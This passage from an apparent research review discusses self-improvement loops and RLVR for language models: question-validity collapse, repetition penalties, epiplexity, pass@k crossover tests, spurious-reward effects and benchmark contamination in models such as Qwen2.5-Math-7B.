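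In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same loop for ten rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its average score in mathematics rose from 46.2% before training to a peak of 49.1% in the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth. By then, the majority answer was correct for only 2% of the questions that had a proper answer.

Many questions had no definite answer because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the proposer's questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. *R-Zero*'s agreement filter made this worse, perhaps because flawed questions tend to split the vote. Only 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid.

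Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether the flawed questions did any harm by having GPT-5.6 Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. A model trained on the repaired set reached 49.9%, compared with 46.5% for one trained on the original set, so the flawed questions explain part of the decline.

To prevent collapse, R-Quest first trains the generator to answer "invalid" when a question has a flaw. During the loop, R-Quest discards a question if five or more of nine responses are "invalid". It also rejects questions that repeat the same task. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth round. Its performance collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined only slightly without the repetition check.

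R-Quest relies on outside information, because GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the examples that teach the generator to spot flaws, and every round reuses some of them. The majority answers used as labels still became less accurate, and by the tenth round they were correct for 55% of the valid questions.

Labels don't always deteriorate. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labeled problems from an existing collection over three rounds, moving on to harder ones as it improved, and the accuracy of its labels rose steadily. That loop had no proposer looking for questions that the model answers inconsistently.

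### Running out of problems

A loop with good labels can still stall. When Pu and colleagues used the filter and true rewards, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, more slowly until step 440 as it reused earlier problems, and then hardly at all. Late in the leak experiment's strict-filter run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems still qualified for training. A falling share of usable problems is an early sign of this failure. Letting more rejected programs through did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside, but they did not test this.

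*RemoteZero* (2026), which trains a model on geospatial questions without labels, tested the effect of a larger supply of questions. With a fixed set, test accuracy rose from 63.2% in the first round to 71.3% in the sixth, but the last round added only 0.5 points. When the set kept growing, accuracy continued to improve substantially.

A proposer can also produce thousands of questions that mostly repeat earlier ones. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare *R-Zero*'s new questions with similar ones from earlier rounds. The share of new questions that repeated an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%. Over the same period, *R-Zero*'s own penalty for repetition fell, as if the questions were becoming more varied.

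The penalty missed the repetition because it compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. *R-Zero* groups questions by wording, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. In the sample that Li, Huang and colleagues examined, it split the most common type of question into 22 groups. If one type makes up 40% of a batch, the penalty for each question of that type should be 0.4, but an even split into 22 groups reduces it to less than 0.02.

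*R-Diverse* has a separate model turn each question into a short Python program, which removes the story and keeps the calculation. It then converts the programs into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, both within a batch and across all earlier rounds. The penalty for repeating earlier rounds is

P = ½ · max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, a − 0.25)

where m is the similarity to the closest earlier question and a is the average similarity to all of them. For example, if m is 0.9 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The generator also practices on some questions from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget them.

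With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was still improving after five rounds and reached 52.6% in mathematics, while *R-Zero* peaked at 49.1% and fell to 42.9%. Removing both the penalty for repeating earlier rounds and the practice on old questions lowered the final score to 49.6%. Separately, comparing questions by their wording instead of their programs lowered it to 50.5%. Even with all the changes, 53% of the new questions in the last round repeated earlier ones.

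The benefit may also be smaller than these results suggest. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran both methods for five rounds in their own setup, *R-Diverse* peaked at 49.8% and *R-Zero* at 49.1%. They also found that a stricter repetition check in R-Quest made the questions more varied but lowered accuracy, perhaps because it rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

### What makes a problem worth learning from

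Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for these stalls in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more learnable information than the last, meaning patterns that the current model can discover and reuse. A list of identical sums or random numbers contains almost no such patterns. A list of varied sums does, but only for a model that can work out the rules of addition and doesn't already know them.

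To make this precise, they look for the model P that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

size of P + average of log(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the model's description, which represents the patterns the model has captured. The second is the information still needed to specify the data given the model, which represents what the model can't predict. The search covers only models within a fixed limit on size and computation. The description length of the best one is called epiplexity, and it measures learnable information. The same data can therefore have higher epiplexity for a strong model than for a weak one.

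Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data. They add up the model's loss on each example when it first sees that example, then subtract its total loss on the same examples after training. The difference is large if the model had a lot to learn and learned it.

Two small experiments used coding tasks like those in *Absolute Zero*. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with higher epiplexity, and writing a program from examples had higher epiplexity than predicting an input or output. During self-play, epiplexity fluctuated widely instead of rising steadily, and the generator eventually got worse.

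This fits their account but doesn't establish it, because they did not build a loop in which epiplexity rises and show that it lasts longer. They recommend improving the proposer and verifier along with the generator, giving the model more capacity over time and bringing in outside information, but don't test these as remedies. They describe the experiments as diagnostic and acknowledge that the measure is new and that some learnable patterns may not help with the task. Their account does explain why difficulty alone is a poor guide, as Bailey and colleagues found when their proposer wrote long theorems of suitable difficulty that taught the generator little.

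### Solutions that become alike

Even with correct labels and new problems, a generator's solutions can become less varied. The usual early sign is falling entropy, as in the version of SGS whose proposer could not learn. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy fell during *Absolute Zero* training. It fell more slowly when the proposer role was not trained, possibly because the shared model got fewer updates.

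A model that has learned to solve a problem should be more certain, so low entropy isn't always harmful. But when the model's attempts are too alike, fewer problems produce a useful mix of successes and failures. An exact verifier doesn't prevent the loss, as the falling coverage in Strozzi's loop showed.

Monitoring entropy can also miss a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that their collapsed model produced text with very high entropy, even though it gave almost the same final answer to every problem. Counting the different final answers across problems would have revealed the collapse.

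One remedy is to reward variety directly, because a correct answer that loses the vote in one round can win a later one only if the model still produces it. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) tested this with EVOL-RL, which encourages novel solutions but still chooses the answer by majority vote. With the vote alone, the accuracy of the majority answer on AIME 2025 improved early and then leveled off, while with EVOL-RL it kept rising and settled at a higher level.

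## Testing whether the ceiling moved

To test whether a loop has exceeded the base model's coverage ceiling, researchers usually plot pass@k for both models. In many of these plots, the trained model scores higher at small k and the base model scores higher at large k, as happened in Strozzi's loop. The point where the curves meet is called a crossover. Much of the debate about whether training adds new abilities concerns what a crossover means and which published ones are real.

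### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Training raises its success rate to 20% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The table shows the average over both problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 15 | 42 |
| 32 | 48 | 50 |
| 64 | 73 | 50 |
| 256 | 99 | 50 |

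The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts. The trained model can never score above 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the problems it never solves.

If the success rate on the second problem had dropped to 0.1% instead of zero, the trained model would score 53% with 64 attempts, still far behind the base model, but 99% with 4,096. It could still solve the problem but would need many more attempts. These two cases are hard to distinguish in a test that stops at 64 attempts.

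An average can also hide new abilities. If training enables a model to solve one problem that its base could not, but makes it unable to solve two that the base could, average pass@k falls.

### The case that training only sharpens

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue and colleagues. In mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. On all six benchmarks, the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained version. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training went on.

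With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with a solve rate below 5%. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's coverage of these problems. Luck is even less likely to explain coverage in programming, where a solution has to pass every unit test.

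They also looked for solutions that only the trained model could produce. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. For two of these problems, they measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a high average probability to each token of a text. The trained model's solutions had perplexities about as low as those of the base model's more typical solutions.

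This last test is weaker than it looks. It covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over thousands of tokens, so a few improbable ones barely change it. If ten tokens in a 5,000-token solution each became ten times less probable, perplexity would rise by less than 0.5%, but the whole solution would be ten billion times less probable.

Changing the training recipe made little difference. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 raised pass@k only slightly. A higher sampling temperature restored the variety of the trained model's output but did not bring its coverage back to the base model's level. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning could do the same.

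### The case that longer training adds reach

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that the ceiling can move. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a varied set of tasks, periodically resetting the reference copy used for the KL penalty so that the model could keep changing. According to Strozzi's summary, pass@k rose across the whole range of k, and the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. On a graph-coloring task, it also solved problems larger than any in its training set.

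The released model did less well in an independent test. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gave it and its base model 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems. The released model was 11.4 percentage points ahead with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. This small but real crossover counts against the claim that long training raises pass@k everywhere. But the test covered only competition mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems its base couldn't on tasks such as graph coloring, where the base may have had much more to learn.

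Other results suggest that the effect of training length is less simple. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RLVR to a trillion-parameter model, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as a short phase of expansion followed by a long phase of sharpening.

Some early growth in coverage may come from the model learning to finish its answers and put them where the grading script looks, since base models often fail to do one or the other. In Yang's tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model ran past the length limit in 78% of its attempts. Its RLVR version was still 38 points ahead with 128 attempts each, but much of that lead could come from learning to finish within the limit. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise found that a short period of reinforcement learning mostly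 taught formatting. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient grading rule, so longer training improved the reasoning somewhat.

That gain may not mean the model learned to solve problems that were previously beyond it. The same paper retested the base version of a small Qwen model on 29 grade-school problems that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards with greedy decoding. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average solve rate on them was 23.5%, so they were fairly easy for it, and the result provides little evidence about harder problems.

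### A loop with no teacher

Unlike RLVR, a STaR loop trains only on successes. Strozzi's experiment is the closest direct test of whether such a loop can raise the model's ceiling. The harder of its two test sets includes programs with four building blocks, while the programs the model trained on had at most three.

| Test set | Attempts | Before the loop (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
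| Easier | 8 | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

On the easier set, going from 8 to 64 attempts added 22 points before the loop and 8.5 points after it. The trained model's additional attempts more often repeated what it had already tried.

The gains also shrank from one round to the next. Averaged over four training runs, the first round raised pass@8 by 7.2 points on the easier set and the second by 1.9. On the harder set, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The slowdown on the harder set is less certain, because when Strozzi tested one of the runs more thoroughly, its second round gained slightly more than its first.

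Coverage fell even though the training data became more varied, with the number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. A developer who monitored only the training data would have missed the fall in coverage.

The experiment used one small model and one artificial language, and ran for only two rounds of self-training. The starting model had already trained on tasks in that language, so the comparison measures what the loop added to a model that knew the basics. Strozzi notes that *ProRL* trained for far longer and with more encouragement to explore, which may be why the two results differ. A later round could still have exceeded the starting model's coverage, but the shrinking gains don't suggest that it would have.

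### When a crossover is real

Many published crossovers are based on a few hundred problems and a gap of a few points. Error bars at each value of k don't show whether the curves really cross, because pass@64 and pass@65 come from the same recorded attempts and are nearly the same measurement. A chance result at one value of k therefore tends to appear at neighboring values too.

Yang tests the whole curve at once. Let

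D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

measured on the same problems. By repeatedly reweighting the problems at random, the test estimates how much D would vary with a different selection of problems, and draws a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. A crossover counts as established only if the band lies wholly above zero at some k and wholly below zero at a larger one.

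Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models with answer limits between about 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one passed, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. In all four cases, the trained and base models' curves crossed between 25 and 74 attempts, but with 1,000 problems the trained models' later losses were too small to rule out chance.

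The crossovers may still be real, since a test on 1,000 problems often misses a small loss. Adding problems helps more than adding attempts per problem. In a simulation based on one of the models, about a million attempts had an 88% chance of detecting the loss when spread over 4,000 problems, but only a 49% chance when spread over 1,000.

The length limit can matter more than the number of problems. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and base models usually write longer and less orderly answers than their trained versions. Yang gave DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model, and its base model the same 1,000 problems under three length limits.

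| Token limit | Base answers cut off (%) | Trained answers cut off (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6 | 12.2 | No crossover |
| 16,000 | 15.5 | 1.9 | Visible but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6 | 0.4 | Established |

Here the tight limit hid a crossover by cutting off correct solutions from the base model. A tight limit can also make trained models appear worse than the base model. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, two trained models had more of their answers cut off than the base model did and fell behind it at every k up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, they showed no established loss.

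On the 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and the *ProRL* model both had established crossovers, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. One of those two stayed ahead of its base model through 128 attempts, and the other started 3.7 points ahead of its base and ended level with it. So a crossover is common but not inevitable, and four models are too few to tell whether size made the difference.

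### Problems gained and problems lost

At k = 128, with 128 attempts per problem, D is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the total. Of the 1,060 problems, the *ProRL* model never solved 33 that its base had solved at least once. Its deficit of 2.1 points implies that it solved 11 that the base had not. DeepScaleR lost 33 and gained 12. Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a problem on average once in 128 attempts has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 128, even without training.

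Luck can't explain the clearest cases. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After *ProRL* training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Yang found the same kind of split throughout the data. Most hard problems became easier, often several times easier, but 2% to 3% of all problems became nearly impossible. The crossovers disappear when those problems are removed.

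On these lost problems, the trained models nearly always finished their answers and formatted them correctly, but on a typical problem more than half of the answers were the same wrong one. One olympiad problem has the answer 179/250, which requires a correction for overlapping regions. The trained model identified the overlap in its reasoning but then dropped the correction, and it answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. Starting the model partway through a correct solution rarely helped. Even given the first 4,096 tokens of one, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

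Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the losses by how RLVR spends its effort. For a problem with solve rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

Raising a problem's solve rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 23% to 40%. Raising it from 12.5% to 25% has almost no effect on pass@256, because success was already almost certain. Most RLVR updates go to problems with at least one success in eight attempts, which the model would usually solve within 256 attempts anyway. These updates can't add coverage, but they keep concentrating the model's probability on fewer solutions. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from 5 to 20 passes over the training data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%,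 while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. These problems normally provide no training signal, so the researchers skipped the usual subtraction of the group's average and gave every wrong answer a negative reward, which pushed the model away from its usual mistakes. On two difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

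Their full method weights each problem by how much it could still add to coverage. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, while standard RLVR fell behind. Three of the four differences were under half a point. The fourth was a rise from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three problems. The method therefore seems good at preventing losses, but there is only slight evidence that it expands the range of problems the model can solve. Its single-attempt accuracy was also lower, at 37.1% on OlympiadBench compared with 39.6% for a standard algorithm.

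### Does every gain have a price?

If training can avoid the losses, they are a flaw in the recipe. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that under certain conditions they are unavoidable. The proof treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that many problems share. If w_j is the probability of choosing strategy j, and q_xj the chance that this strategy solves problem x, the solve rate is

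p_x = Σ w_j · q_xj

Training makes strategies with a high average success rate more likely and the others less likely.

For example, suppose three-quarters of the problems can be solved only with algebra and the rest only with geometry, and the right method always works. A base model that chooses algebra 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 55%. If training makes it choose algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 70%, but the solve rate on the geometry problems falls from 40% to 10%. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all the problems and the trained model solves 95%.

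Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the solve rate on at least one problem. A crossover also requires the hardest problems to depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. The solve rates on those problems then fall below the base model's lowest solve rate, so the base model must have the higher pass@k when k is large enough.

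The loss of coverage disappears when the conditions fail. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, using it more often helps everywhere. The crossover also disappears if the model can adjust its strategy for each problem separately, which is why the idealized round of filtering and retraining never lowered coverage.

The proof keeps every q_xj fixed, so training can change how often the model uses a strategy but can't improve the strategy or create a new one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve depends on this assumption, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about it. A published curve for Qwen2.5-7B fits the theory: the trained model scores 14.9 points above the base model with one attempt and 0.8 points below it with 256. But many explanations predict a curve of that shape, and nobody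 has measured whether a real model's strategies are as specialized as the proof requires.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

Pass@k measures what a model can reach but not what training changed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied that change by having a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and its RLVR version write one solution together. The base model writes the text except where the two models' top choices for the next token differ. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the solution uses the trained model's choice.

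On 120 AIME problems, pass@1 was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the hybrid, so borrowing about one token in 25 from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain. Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later choices added more but were hard to imitate. When a simple rule made the base model write "Wait" at points where the trained model often does, accuracy dropped to 4.5%. The gain seems to depend on choosing the right word at the right moment, and three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording.

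Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain without training, using Karan and Du's method of sharpening the base model's distribution. The method recovered between 18% and 27% of the RLVR gain on MATH500, depending on the model, and gave no consistent improvement on AIME. These results are weaker than the earlier report that the method rivals reinforcement learning, at least for hard problems with long solutions. They don't rule out sharpening more broadly, because the sampler is approximate and often failed to finish its answers.

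The hybrid also had the widest coverage, solving 67.5% of problems with 256 attempts at each, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. An 8-billion-parameter pair gave the same ordering, with 72.5% for the hybrid, 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base. Choosing one model or the other for each whole solution, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, did not produce this benefit.

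So the trained model's own coverage understates what it learned. Its decisions were useful on problems it could no longer solve by itself, perhaps because it had lost the variety needed to solve them. But Zhang and colleagues don't claim it found solutions unavailable to the base model. The hybrid also runs both models at every token, so 256 of its attempts take more compute than 256 attempts by either model alone.

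### Why zero successes prove little

The most direct evidence that the ceiling moved would be a problem that the trained model can solve and the base model cannot. In practice, "cannot solve" means that the model failed every time in a limited number of attempts. A model with a 1% solve rate has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Zero successes in 64 attempts are compatible with any solve rate up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

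Selecting problems because the base model failed them adds a bias. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 1% of its attempts. After 64 attempts per problem, about 53 will look unsolvable. If the same model, without any training, makes another 64 attempts at each of those 53, it will solve about 25 of them. A study that used a trained model for the second set of attempts might credit all 25 to training.

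Real data contain many such zeros. In Strozzi's experiment, some types of task appeared beyond the starting model, but each had five tasks or fewer in the test set. With a larger sample, the model solved between 5% and 38% of tasks of these types. The problem also affects apparent losses. Yang found 22 problems that the *ProRL* model had failed 256 times although its base had solved them. With more than 4,000 further attempts at each, the trained model solved nine of them.

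This also makes it risky to predict coverage from a smaller test. Solve rates of one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand will both usually produce no success in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% at the first rate and 4% at the second. Yang therefore trained several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured their coverage directly, with up to 4,096 attempts at each of the hard problems in a set of 3,000. Four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096, though gaps that small are within the margin of error. A version that learned from reference solutions was ahead of the base model throughout and finished with a statistically significant lead of 24 problems.

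### What would count as exceeding coverage

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reasonably counts the boundary as moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts. To avoid the selection bias, the base model should also get as many fresh attempts as the trained model at the problems it failed. Reporting gained and lost problems separately helps, because a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times and saw some become solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

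The base and trained models also need to be tested under equally good conditions. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model on 50 hard problems, with 192 attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved only if a judge model unanimously accepted both the reasoning and the answer. Without extended thinking, the model solved 10% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 52% after. But the base model already solved 50% with thinking on, so training had mostly made available in one mode what the model could already do in the other. With thinking on, the trained model solved 60%, a lead of five problems over the base model, which is suggestive but small for a set of 50.

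Even a clean result, such as Self-Guided Self-Play's on its list of theorems, holds only for the number of attempts tested. No experiment can show whether the base model would have proved the same theorems with a million times as many attempts, and the answer would matter little in practice.

### When reliability is a capability

The distinction between sharpening and new ability is less clear when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and training raises a model's accuracy per step from 95% to 99.9%. Its solve rate on the whole task then rises from about one in 28,500 to 82%. The base model already got each step right 19 times out of 20, so training only sharpened its performance on individual steps. But the base model would have only a 30% chance of solving the whole task even once in 10,000 attempts, so one can reasonably call solving it a new capability.

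Some tasks also allow only one attempt. A program that sends emails or makes payments usually can't try 10,000 times and keep the best result, and a failed attempt may do damage. For these tasks, pass@1 is the relevant ceiling and high coverage helps little.

Some evidence suggests that training extends coverage on tasks of this kind. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents over 64 attempts at each task, with up to five interactions per attempt. Agents trained with reinforcement learning clearly beat the base model on one category of task, beat it modestly on a second, and matched its coverage on a third. On the first category, training the model to imitate examples left it below the base model, so exposure to the training tasks alone was not enough to extend coverage. The experiment did not vary the sampling temperature, which affects how much each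 model gains from extra attempts, and a task with five interactions is still short.

Long tasks also make the losses more serious. If training makes a model almost perfect on 199 steps of a 200-step task but causes it to always get the remaining step wrong, its average accuracy per step rises to over 99%, but it never completes the task.

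## Curated data or new capability

If a trained model solves problems that its base model fails in the same number of attempts, the loop has passed the coverage ceiling for that number, but we still don't know where the gain came from. Skeptics can argue that it came from people, who chose problems of the right kind and difficulty, supplied the answers and decided what the filter would accept. A stronger model may also have written some of the solutions, and the base model had already trained on a large amount of human mathematics. On this view, a loop is an elaborate way to deliver curated data, and training directly on well-chosen examples would work just as well.

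Some results in earlier sections fit this view. The curriculum that raised pass@256 included a teacher's worked solutions, and models that judged their own puzzle solutions improved less than models given true labels.

Defenders of the loop can reply that a verifier adds information even if it never supplies a solution. Suppose a model writes 1,000 different solutions to a problem, all equally probable, and exactly one is correct. Identifying the correct one takes log₂(1000), or about 10, bits of information, all of which come from the verifier. If training on that solution then helps with other problems, the model has learned something that nobody wrote down for it, as AlphaZero did when it learned to play chess from the rules alone.

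People also built the verifier, so even this loop relies on outside information. But information is an awkward measure in mathematics. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that the answer to a well-posed problem already follows from the question:

H(answer | question) = 0

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know the question. Training can't reduce it below zero, but it can make the answer easier to compute. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but we don't credit the people who wrote them with AlphaZero's skill. So asking who supplied the information is little help in deciding whether a capability is new. It is more useful to remove one ingredient at a time and check whether the gain remains.

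### Six controls

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train once on a fixed set with the same number of examples | More data helped, not repeated rounds |
| Spend the same compute on sampling from the base model | More attempts helped, not training |
| Freeze the proposer | The untrained model could already write the useful problems |
| Give random or wrong rewards | Training draws out existing habits, whatever the verifier accepts |
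| Test on problems newer than the training data | The model had memorized the test |
| Repeat the experiment with another model family | One family's pretraining explains the gain |

A fixed training set often accounts for much of the improvement. In Schröder's loop, a single round on the same number of programs produced 6.3 of the 8.4 points gained. In the Self-Guided Self-Play experiments by Bailey and colleagues, the version with a frozen proposer still beat plain reinforcement learning, so part of the benefit came from problems the model could already write before training.

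These comparisons can't show whether a model had memorized the test or would have improved under almost any reward. In 2025, researchers found signs of both in the models that many self-improvement studies use.

### Rewards unrelated to the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

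| Answers that earn a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the base model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect mostly disappeared in other model families, where Llama and OLMo models generally stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards. The gains also shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

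Gupta and Joshi describe a similar contrast with partly wrong rewards. With rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

Shao, Li and colleagues first looked for a habit that training might be strengthening. Before training, about 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers included Python code, although nothing ran it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code above 90%, but this increase can't fully explain the improvement. If every answer included code, and answers with code were no more accurate than before, the score would rise only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

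It is also unclear how random rewards could strengthen any habit, since on average they push the model in no particular direction. In a 2026 revision, Shao, Li and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before clipping stops it. A token at 90% would be clipped only above 108%, which it can't reach, so clipping never limits its rise. Over many updates, this asymmetry could favor whatever the model already tends to do.

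### Problems the model had seen before

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that the model had trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could complete the question word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (% exact) | Llama-3.1-8B (% exact) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
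| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often without having seen the question. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, it answered 2% correctly.

Part of the apparent gain came from formatting. The official chat format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's score on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that training largely restored the score the model had without that format.

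They then ran the experiment on problems that no model could have memorized. A program generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, and the model trained on 700 of each length. Because many answers were long decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, it was

r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model says 99.5, the reward is about 0.75.

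With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the starting model's best-of-16 score. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly wrecked the model's performance. This supports the reply to the curation objection, because the improvement depended on the verifier's judgments and the problems were new. But the best of 16 attempts is a low estimate of what the starting model can solve, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not surpass that score even with correct rewards.

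Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers on MATH-500, but its predictions of the full text got worse. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to the Qwen model's middle layers, where strengthening or weakening particular neurons could raise or lower its score on contaminated benchmarks. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination.

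However, their tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show. They also chose Minerva as a contaminated benchmark because the model's score on it rose so much, but the model could complete almost none of Minerva's questions in Wu and colleagues' test. The model may have memorized the solutions in some other form, or something else may have caused the gain.

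### Gains that contamination doesn't explain

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved under random rewards when they turned clipping off. With clipping on, performance sometimes fell, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

Chen, Li and colleagues also found that random rewards helped a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down. The effect therefore isn't limited to Qwen, but contamination could still explain it, because they note that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500. A small Qwen model that may also be contaminated gained much less, so contamination alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

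Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose. If n of G answers to a question are correct, the total push that accurate rewards would give to the correct ones is

n(G − n)/G

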